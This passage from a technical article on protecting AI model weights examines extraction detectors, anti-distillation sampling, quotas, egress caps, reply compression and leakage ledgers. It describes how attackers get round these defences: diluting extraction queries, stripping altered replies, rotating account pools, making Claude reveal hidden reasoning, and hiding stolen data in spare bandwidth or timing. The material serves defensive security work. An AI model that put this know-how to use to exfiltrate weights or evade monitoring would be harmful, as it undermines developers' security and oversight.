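A single request for training data often looks like any other request, so detectors look for patterns across many requests. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, convert each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then compare 1,500 incoming prompts with ordinary prompts from the past, using a measure called maximum mean discrepancy:

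MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y).

Here x and x′ are ordinary prompts, y and y′ are incoming ones, and k is the similarity of two prompts. If the average similarity is 0.6 within each group and between the two, the result is 0. If it is 0.6 within each group but only 0.5 between them, the result is 0.2. The detector raises an alarm when the result is higher than usual for two sets of ordinary prompts, so it needs no examples of attacks.

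In tests with 14 combinations of attack and ordinary prompts, the detector recognised every batch that contained only attack prompts. It caught 93.7 percent of batches when attack prompts made up a tenth of the total, but only 59 percent when they made up a twentieth. It raised false alarms for 0.3 percent of ordinary batches. A service with 500 million requests a day would have about 333,000 batches, and so about 1,000 false alarms.

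Even Alibaba's peak, at 0.6 percent of all traffic, would be much more diluted than anything in these tests, so the provider would have to group suspicious accounts first and test each group separately. The test attacks also used templates, medical questions and text from Wikipedia, which differ from what many customers send. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed their own customers' requests to Claude, and that Xiaomi replayed its users' conversations. Such prompts come from real users, so their content may not look unusual.

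Some companies may not need to query the model themselves. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought records of conversations with Claude from data vendors, who had obtained them from services that pass on users' requests.

### Making replies worse to learn from

Another approach is to change the replies so that students learn less from them. Jiang's *DistillGuard* (2026) tested nine configurations of these defences on three benchmarks and found that most gave little protection against even the simplest attacker.

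Antidistillation sampling (Savani et al., 2025) raises the probability of tokens that are likely to harm a student's training. It can reduce the student's accuracy by about 40 percent, but it also reduces the original model's accuracy by about 20 percent, which few paying customers would accept. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai et al., 2026) showed that even this protection depends on a passive attacker. The altered answers often contain repetitive passages, and deleting these before training, with no extra queries, raised the student's accuracy well above the level in the original tests.

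Libon and colleagues argue that a claim about such a defence should specify how many queries the attacker can make, how many different prompts they have, and what the interface lets them control. For example, some services let users write the beginning of the model's reply, an option Anthropic removed starting with Claude Opus 4.6.

*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to make the replies to different accounts overlap without changing the quality of each reply. The server derives the random seed from the topic of the prompt and the number of times the account has asked about that topic. A customer with one account sees normal variation, but two accounts that each ask their third question about the same topic get the same seed and tend to receive similar answers.

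In the simplest version, which has no prompts, 50 accounts that each make 1,000 requests all receive the same 1,000 outputs. The theoretical limit on the gap between a student's performance on its training data and on new data normally shrinks in proportion to 1/√(KT), where K is the number of accounts and T is the number of requests per account. Under this scheme it shrinks only in proportion to 1/√T, so with 50 accounts the limit is about seven times (√50) as high. Diao and colleagues report that students also did worse in experiments with images, mathematics and computer code.

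With real prompts, the effect depends on how many different questions the task allows. Someone who sends different questions through each account would get fewer overlapping answers, and the large campaigns covered many kinds of work. The scheme also relies on a secret key, which is too small for a limit on bulk data to protect.

Anthropic looks for groups of accounts belonging to the same organisation, blocks requests that its classifiers flag as extraction, and can require suspicious users to prove their identity. Claude also returns a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, though Moonshot and DeepSeek found ways to make it reproduce the original. Jacob Klein, who heads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that stopping the problem completely is very hard but slowing it is worth the effort, according to Adevărul's *Mii de conturi false, folosite pentru accesarea modelelor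 Anthropic*. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts traced to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to another pool.

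## Rate limits, egress caps and a worked ledger

How long a thief needs to collect a useful copy depends on how many bits leave each day. To find that figure, a provider multiplies the bits each output can carry by the number of times the service sends it, and adds up the results:

bits per day = Σ (uses per day × bits per use).

A service much smaller than the one in the earlier examples might handle 2 million requests a day with replies of 500 tokens, which is 1 billion tokens a day. At 17 bits per token (16.6 rounded up), that comes to 2.1 gigabytes a day. If text were the only output, an attacker who controlled the server and received every reply would need 470 days to copy a 1-terabyte model.

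### Quotas and lifetime totals

A provider can set quotas at several levels. For this service, they might look like this:

| Limit | Example | Minimum for a terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| per request | 500 tokens | 941 million requests |
| per account | 100 requests a day | 26,000 years with one account |
| per organisation | 10,000 requests a day | 258 years with one organisation |
| whole service, per day | 2 million requests | 470 days |
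| whole service, lifetime | 31 gigabytes | never complete |

The figure for a single account does not hold against an attacker with many accounts. Together, 20,000 accounts with 100 requests each can receive everything the service sends, which brings the minimum back to 470 days. A quota per organisation has the same weakness, since an attacker would need only 200 fake organisations. Identity checks make each new account more expensive, but the limit on leakage then depends on how reliable those checks are.

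A limit on the whole service applies no matter who owns the accounts. A daily limit sets a minimum time for stealing the weights, and a lifetime limit prevents a thief from ever finishing a copy larger than that limit.

Honest replies also use up a lifetime total. Suppose a thief can compress the weights 16-fold, as Brown and colleagues claimed for a small model, so that a copy takes 62.5 gigabytes. A cautious provider might allow half of that, or 31 gigabytes, over the model's lifetime. At 2.1 gigabytes a day, the service would reach the total in 15 days, and the provider would have to withdraw the model. If a trusted server replayed the text and held it to 0.083 bits per token, the same total would last over eight years. A strict lifetime total is therefore practical only when each reply uses very few bits.

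Quotas for accounts and organisations are still worth having. Without them, one customer could use up the total shared by all customers, by accident or to shut the service down. Quotas also slow outsiders who try to copy a model through queries. Carlini and colleagues needed almost 20 million queries to copy the last layer of OpenAI's ada. At 100 requests a day, that would take one account about 550 years, though 20,000 accounts could do it in about ten days.

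### Limiting what leaves the site

The gateway enforces the quotas and keeps the ledger, so both fail if an attacker takes it over or finds a way around it. An *egress cap* limits the total data that leaves the hosts or the site, whatever the data contains. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (2026) gives the example of a processor with one outgoing wire that can carry 100 gigabytes a day, a limit that holds even if an attacker fully controls the processor.

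Ryan Greenblatt made the case for such caps in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024), published by an AI safety research group. His argument compares the size of a model with everything its servers will send out over its lifetime:

- If a developer expected its best model to process vastly more tokens in use than in training, it would usually do better to spend more on training. Use should therefore exceed training by a factor of 10 or 100 at most.
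- Under the Chinchilla scaling rule, a developer who cares mainly about capability trains a model on about 20 tokens per parameter.
- Most of the tokens a model processes are probably prompts, which don't have to leave the site.

Greenblatt concluded that a top model's lifetime output would be at most a few orders of magnitude larger than the model, and could be about the same size. He expected the argument to work less well for cheaper models that developers train for heavy use.

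He imagined that GPT-6, then a hypothetical model, wrote a short book of 100,000 tokens for each of the 8 billion people on Earth, or 8 × 10¹⁴ tokens in total. He guessed that the model's weights would take up 100 terabytes after compression, and that its replies might compress to 0.1 bits per token. At that rate, all the books would take up 10 terabytes, a tenth of the size of the weights.

Both of those guesses were optimistic. When Fabien Roger tested the compression on small models for Greenblatt, he got below 1 bit per token but doubted that 0.1 was achievable without further measures. At 1 bit per token, the books would take 100 terabytes, as much as the weights. The size of the weights matters just as much. A reader commenting on *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* estimated that current frontier models take up 1 to 10 terabytes, and the post's author largely agreed. The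 reader based the estimate on Elon Musk's figure of 3 trillion parameters for xAI's Grok-3 and Grok-4 and on Anthropic's reference to "multi-terabyte model weights" in a report of February 2026.

Greenblatt estimated about a 25 percent chance that upload limits could, fairly cheaply, force attackers to defeat the data centre's physical security to get the weights. He gave about a 60 percent chance to the weaker claim that compressing and restricting uploads would be a useful line of defence. He is not a security expert, and no expert had reviewed the post, so these are one informed person's estimates.

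His design relies on counting being simple. The data centre has a single entrance for people, power and cables. Optical splitters copy the outgoing signal to several independent monitors, some of them built from unusual hardware in case an attacker has tampered with standard chips. The monitors need no internet connection, because a guard can read the total from a display. The outgoing cables should be too slow to carry the weights in a short time, so some protection remains if every monitor fails. Incoming data can use separate one-way cables at full speed.

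### From a proposal to a draft standard

Anthropic introduced egress controls in May 2025, along with the other security measures for Claude Opus 4. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) calls them "preliminary" and more experimental than the other measures, most of which follow established practice. The company expected to lower the limits over time until even an attacker who had broken into much of the system could hardly move the weights out unnoticed. It gave no figure for the limit.

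Anthropic reported that the controls helped immediately. To set a limit, its staff had to find out what data was leaving and why, which made unusual transfers easier to detect. Anthropic also saw the controls as preparation in case it had to keep weights on *air-gapped* networks, which have no connection to outside networks. The security standard as a whole covers criminals, corporate spies and ordinary insiders, but not states that target the company specifically or insiders with access to the systems that process the weights.

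There is little public information about later progress. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* lists preventing the theft of its models among its security goals. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) still cited the 2025 controls as its example of egress limits in use. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, the study of reply compression, has five authors, two of whom work at Anthropic.

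The most detailed guidance comes from a draft standard for defending against much stronger attackers, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). It describes protection against the top-priority operations of the most capable states, with budgets of up to $1 billion. Its goal is for AI companies to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029. Security staff from several AI companies contributed, although being named on the draft does not mean they endorse all of it.

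The draft puts every system that needs direct access to the weights into a *weight enclave*, an isolated network inside a single building. Hardware limits the rate at which data can leave the enclave. The limit should be low enough to make theft of the weights infeasible even if nobody detects the attempt. Thiergart and colleagues say this requires the model to be much larger than the output that has to cross the boundary. If it isn't, the organisation needs other controls.

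Their draft makes the condition easier to meet by leaving out the public. The surrounding network has no external connections, and its main purpose is to support companies whose most valuable models do research internally. The company can then save bandwidth in ways that a public service often can't:

- Programs that need large amounts of model output run inside the enclave.
- The enclave removes the model's intermediate reasoning and sends only the answer.
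- It combines many results into one before sending them.
- The strongest model writes a plan for an experiment, and a weaker model outside carries it out.

Enclaves in different buildings may not have a direct network connection. If a transfer exceeds the limit, staff have to carry it on encrypted disks. This would disrupt training spread over several sites, and the draft lists the problem as an open question. The cap also doesn't cover data carried out on disks, so the disks need their own controls.

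### Traffic, spare capacity and multiple sites

A cap can't be lower than the traffic customers need, and a busy service can send out as much data as the model's weights contain within days or hours. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimated the output of a 72-processor system running DeepSeek-R1, an open model with 671 billion parameters. At up to 10,000 tokens per second per processor and 2 bytes per token, the system sends about 1.4 megabytes per second, or 124 gigabytes a day. The weights take up 1.34 terabytes at 16 bits each, so one system could send that much data in 11 days, and 100 systems could send it in under three hours. The reader who estimated the size of frontier models also estimated that a large data centre sends out 1 to 10 terabytes a day, about the size of those models' weights.

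Images make the problem worse. In Sarbakysh and Moskvin's tests, a model that produced one 1024 × 1024 image every two seconds sent up to 700 kilobytes per second. Text answers of about 500 words, produced equally often, used far less bandwidth. The tests concerned the use of bandwidth limits to show an inspector that a company isn't secretly training a model, but the same traffic would count against an egress cap.

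However, an attacker who wants to stay hidden can't use the full cap. If every reply turned to nonsense for a day, customers would complain. The attacker has to let the honest replies through and use only the *spare capacity*, the difference between the cap and the honest traffic. The example service sends about 4 gigabytes of plain text a day, at 4 bytes per token:

| Cap per day | Time for a terabyte, whole cap | Time for a terabyte, spare capacity |
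|---|---|---|
| 50 GB | 20 days | 22 days |
| 10 GB | 100 days | 167 days |
| 5 GB | 200 days | 1,000 days |

Cutting the cap from 50 to 5 gigabytes makes an open theft take 10 times as long and a hidden one 46 times as long. The provider should therefore focus on bringing the cap close to real traffic. Only the figures in the middle column are guaranteed, because those in the last column assume that honest replies contain no stolen data, and an attacker may be able to hide data inside plausible text.

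Daily peaks make a tight cap difficult. If the busiest hour has three times the average traffic, a fixed limit has to allow 139 kilobytes per second, which adds up to 12 gigabytes a day. A better limiter lets unused allowance accumulate up to a maximum B and refills it at a steady rate C. Over T days, no more than

B + C × T

can then leave. With B = 1 gigabyte and C = 5 gigabytes a day, the service can handle its peaks, and the saved allowance shortens the 200 days by only a few hours.

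Sites that hold the same weights need to share one limit. Suppose a provider spreads the example service over ten sites and caps each at 0.5 gigabytes a day. An attacker who breaks into one site needs 2,000 days to copy the file, but one who breaks into all ten can take a different tenth from each and finish in 200. Sites that run identical software may well share the weakness an attacker exploits, so the provider should plan for 200 days.

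The same applies to individual machines. If 10,000 servers may each send 1 gigabyte a day, an attacker can take a ten-thousandth of the file from each and copy the whole terabyte in 2.4 hours. Limits on single machines also interfere with normal operation. Sarbakysh and Moskvin found that loading a model onto the processors broke their limit of 1 megabyte per second, even though the model's later output stayed below it. A limit at the edge of the site avoids this problem as long as the weights come from storage inside.

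Greenblatt also considered an attacker who uses the company's own processors to train a smaller imitation of the model and sends that out instead. This would leave less data to send, but Greenblatt thought the training would be very hard to hide because it would occupy many processors for a long time.

### Compressing replies to lower the cap

If honest replies take fewer bits, the provider can lower the cap without turning customers away. Greenblatt's scheme puts one copy of a weak model, whose theft the provider could tolerate, inside the protected site and another outside. The strong model writes a reply inside. The weak model predicts each token, and an *arithmetic coder* uses about −log₂ p bits to encode a token that the weak model gave probability p. The outside copy makes the same predictions and uses them to recover the text.

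In the earlier example, "Paris" has a probability of 0.844 and takes 0.24 bits, while "located" has a probability of 0.042 and takes 4.6 bits. An arbitrary token takes about as many bits as before, or more. A compromised server can still fill the compressed stream with stolen data, but the stream can carry much less of it.

This works much like the perplexity filter, because the compressed length of a text with n tokens is n times the base-2 logarithm of its perplexity. But the cap limits the total instead of testing each reply separately, so a few unusual but legitimate replies cause no problem.

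Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues measured how far replies can shrink. Their figures, applied to the example service, give:

| Form in which replies leave | Share of the 17-bit size | Traffic per day |
|---|---|---|
| plain text | – | 4 GB |
| 17-bit token numbers | 1 | 2.1 GB |
| compressed with a weak model | 0.18 | 383 MB |
| weak model with an adapter for the topic | 0.10 | 213 MB |
| shortened by the strong model, then compressed | 0.034 | 72 MB |
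| ten yes/no answers | – | 2.5 MB |

The two middle methods return exactly the text the strong model wrote. For the ratio of 0.10, the software picked an adapter using only the prompt. It found the right topic only 55 percent of the time, but even an adapter for the wrong topic improved compression, because most conversations have a lot in common.

To test shortening, which changes the text, the researchers had the strong model write full solutions to competition maths problems and then restate each as briefly as possible. A single restatement compressed to 0.039 of the original size, and the shortest of ten to 0.034. Ordinary solutions to these problems already compressed to 0.073, so about half the gain over chat came from the type of text. Choosing the most compressible version changed accuracy by only a few percentage points. They did not test whether short answers are as clear or as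 useful for learning.

Sending only ten yes/no answers would reduce the traffic far more. The user talks to a weak model outside, which drafts a solution and asks ten questions about it, such as whether a certain step is correct. The strong model answers each question with one bit, and the weak model revises its solution. The questions add no traffic, because the strong model's side can run a copy of the weak model and work out what it will ask.

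The headline result is that this recovered 23 to 72 percent of the gap between Anthropic's small Haiku model and its large Opus model on easier tests. Most of the improvement did not come from Opus, however. As a comparison, the researchers had Haiku answer its own questions:

| Problems that Haiku missed and Opus solved | Number | Haiku answers itself | Opus answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| school maths (GSM8K) | 110 | 19% | 23% |
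| algebra | 85 | 29% | 28% |
| geometry | 51 | 28% | 37% |
| number theory | 12 | 67% | 72% |
| science, multiple choice | 15 | 40% | 40% |
| Python programming | 44 | 36% | 38% |
| competition maths (AIME) | 34 | 11% | 7% |
| expert questions (HLE) | 206 | 6.5% | 7.9% |

The 72 percent comes from only 12 problems. Geometry is the only test with a large gain from the ten bits. The transcripts also suggest that the bits helped little, since Opus had answered "yes" to every question in 31 percent of the problems that Haiku corrected. Opus could also see the correct solution when it answered, which it could not do in real use. Allowing 100 questions instead of 10 helped little. When Opus also wrote the questions, the programming score rose to 52 percent, but the text of those questions would count against the cap.

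Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues suggest applying stricter limits to stronger models and restricting only the strongest to yes/no answers. The evidence so far is much stronger for compressing text than for replacing it with ten bits. They also warn that good compression helps an imitator, who can learn more from each bit that leaves.

Compression also creates practical problems. Both copies of the weak model must make identical predictions, and a small rounding difference can garble everything after it. The researchers restart the coder at regular intervals to limit the damage, but consider the problem unsolved. Packet overhead is another problem when messages are short. Greenblatt imagined sending ten tokens for each of 128 users in one message, which would take about 100 bits at his optimistic rate. Standard internet packet headers take at least 320 bits, so the provider would need its own,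 more compact format.

Karvonen suggested in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* that weak models could compress image and audio files and also filter out unlikely ones, but he offered no measurements.

### The smaller of two limits

A reply that reaches a user has to pass both the gateway and the cap. Suppose the gateway's formats allow at most 2^L different transcripts over some period, where L is the ledger's total. The cap allows at most about 2^K, where K = B + C × T in bits. A transcript that passes both must belong to both sets, so there can't be more transcripts than in the smaller one. By the transcript bound,

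leakage ≤ the smaller of L and K.

The ledger is more precise than the cap because it can count a yes/no answer as one bit even if the message carrying it takes up a thousand. It can also use replay. But its count is correct only if the gateway enforces every format and nothing leaves by another route, such as a backup, an administrator's remote login or a forgotten debugging port. The cap is cruder because it counts headers and padding in full, but it includes traffic on all those routes if it covers every cable.

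For the cap to survive a break-in at the gateway, a separate device has to enforce it. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's prototype would not be enough. Its monitoring program samples traffic every 15 seconds and raises an alarm, but it runs on the machines it monitors, so an attacker who controlled them could falsify the numbers. A slow physical link avoids this problem because its capacity limits traffic regardless of what the machines report. The architecture in *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* takes a similar precaution by sending all traffic through a device outside the computing nodes. That device records cryptographic commitments, which fix what was sent without revealing it, and inspectors later check randomly selected outputs.

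A limit on bytes does not count information sent through the timing of messages. If the gateway releases replies at fixed times, their timing carries little information, but an attacker who has taken over the gateway can ignore the schedule. Greenblatt therefore thought that the computers operating the cable might also have to stay secure.

### A worked ledger

Suppose the example service offers more than text. Every token comes with the top 20 log-probabilities, customers export twenty adapters a day of the size calculated earlier, and each reply carries one of 256 error codes. The ledger for one day is:

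| Output | Number per day | Bits each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| tokens | 1 billion | 17 | 2.1 GB |
| top-20 log-probabilities | 1 billion lists | 660 | 82.5 GB |
| adapters | 20 | 4.7 billion | 11.7 GB |
| error codes | 2 million | 8 | 2 MB |
| all outputs | | | 96.4 GB |

Releasing every reply at the next five-second mark would add about 0.9 megabytes for timing, too little to visibly change the total. Log-probabilities account for 86 percent of the total, although few customers need them. One exported adapter counts for as many bytes as almost seven hours of text from the entire service.

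The provider can now compare the effect of different restrictions, for an exact copy and for one that the thief has compressed 16-fold:

| Outputs offered | Ledger per day | Exact copy | Compressed copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| everything | 96.4 GB | 10 days | 16 hours |
| no log-probabilities | 13.9 GB | 72 days | 4.5 days |
| text, codes, and log-probabilities for 1% of requests | 3.0 GB | 339 days | 21 days |
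| text and codes only | 2.1 GB | 470 days | 29 days |
| text and codes, with replay | 12.4 MB | 221 years | 14 years |

Removing only the log-probabilities makes the theft take seven times as long. Removing only the adapters would raise the minimum time from 10 days to only 12. Offering log-probabilities for 1 percent of requests still gives researchers 20,000 scored replies a day and weakens protection much less than offering them to everyone.

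With replay, the error codes make up a sixth of what remains, unless errors replace replies instead of accompanying them.

Now add a cap with some room above the honest traffic. The last column gives the time for an exact copy if the gateway or the replay check fails and only the cap still works:

| Service | Ledger per day | Cap per day | Limit that binds | Exact copy | Cap alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
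| everything | 96.4 GB | 120 GB | ledger | 10 days | 8 days |
| plain text and codes | 2.1 GB | 5 GB | ledger | 470 days | 200 days |
| the same, with replay | 12.4 MB | 5 GB | ledger | 221 years | 200 days |
| text compressed to a tenth | 2.1 GB | 0.3 GB | cap | 9 years | 9 years |
| the same, with replay | 12.4 MB | 0.3 GB | ledger | 221 years | 9 years |
| text shortened and compressed | 2.1 GB | 0.1 GB | cap | 27 years | 27 years |

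If a thief compresses the weights 16-fold, all these times shrink by the same factor. The 200 days become 12.5 days, and the 9 years become about 7 months.

For plain text, the ledger is the stricter limit. Each 17-bit choice is sent as 4 bytes (32 bits) of text, so the cap has to allow about twice as many bits as the ledger counts and serves only as a backup. When the text is compressed, the cap becomes the stricter limit unless the provider also uses replay. Replay gives the strongest protection while everything works, but if the cap is loose, a single failure at the gateway would reduce the minimum time needed to extract the weights from 221 years to 200 days. With compressed replies, the minimum after such a failure would be 9 years.

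A cap of 0.3 gigabytes a day leaves no room for the other services. One adapter of 0.59 gigabytes would use up almost two days' allowance, so customers would have to keep their adapters on the server. Log-probabilities for just 1 percent of requests take 0.8 gigabytes a day. Researchers could still run their analysis inside the site and take out only the results. For example, the total log-probabilities of the 20,000 replies, at 21 bits per reply, come to 53 kilobytes altogether.
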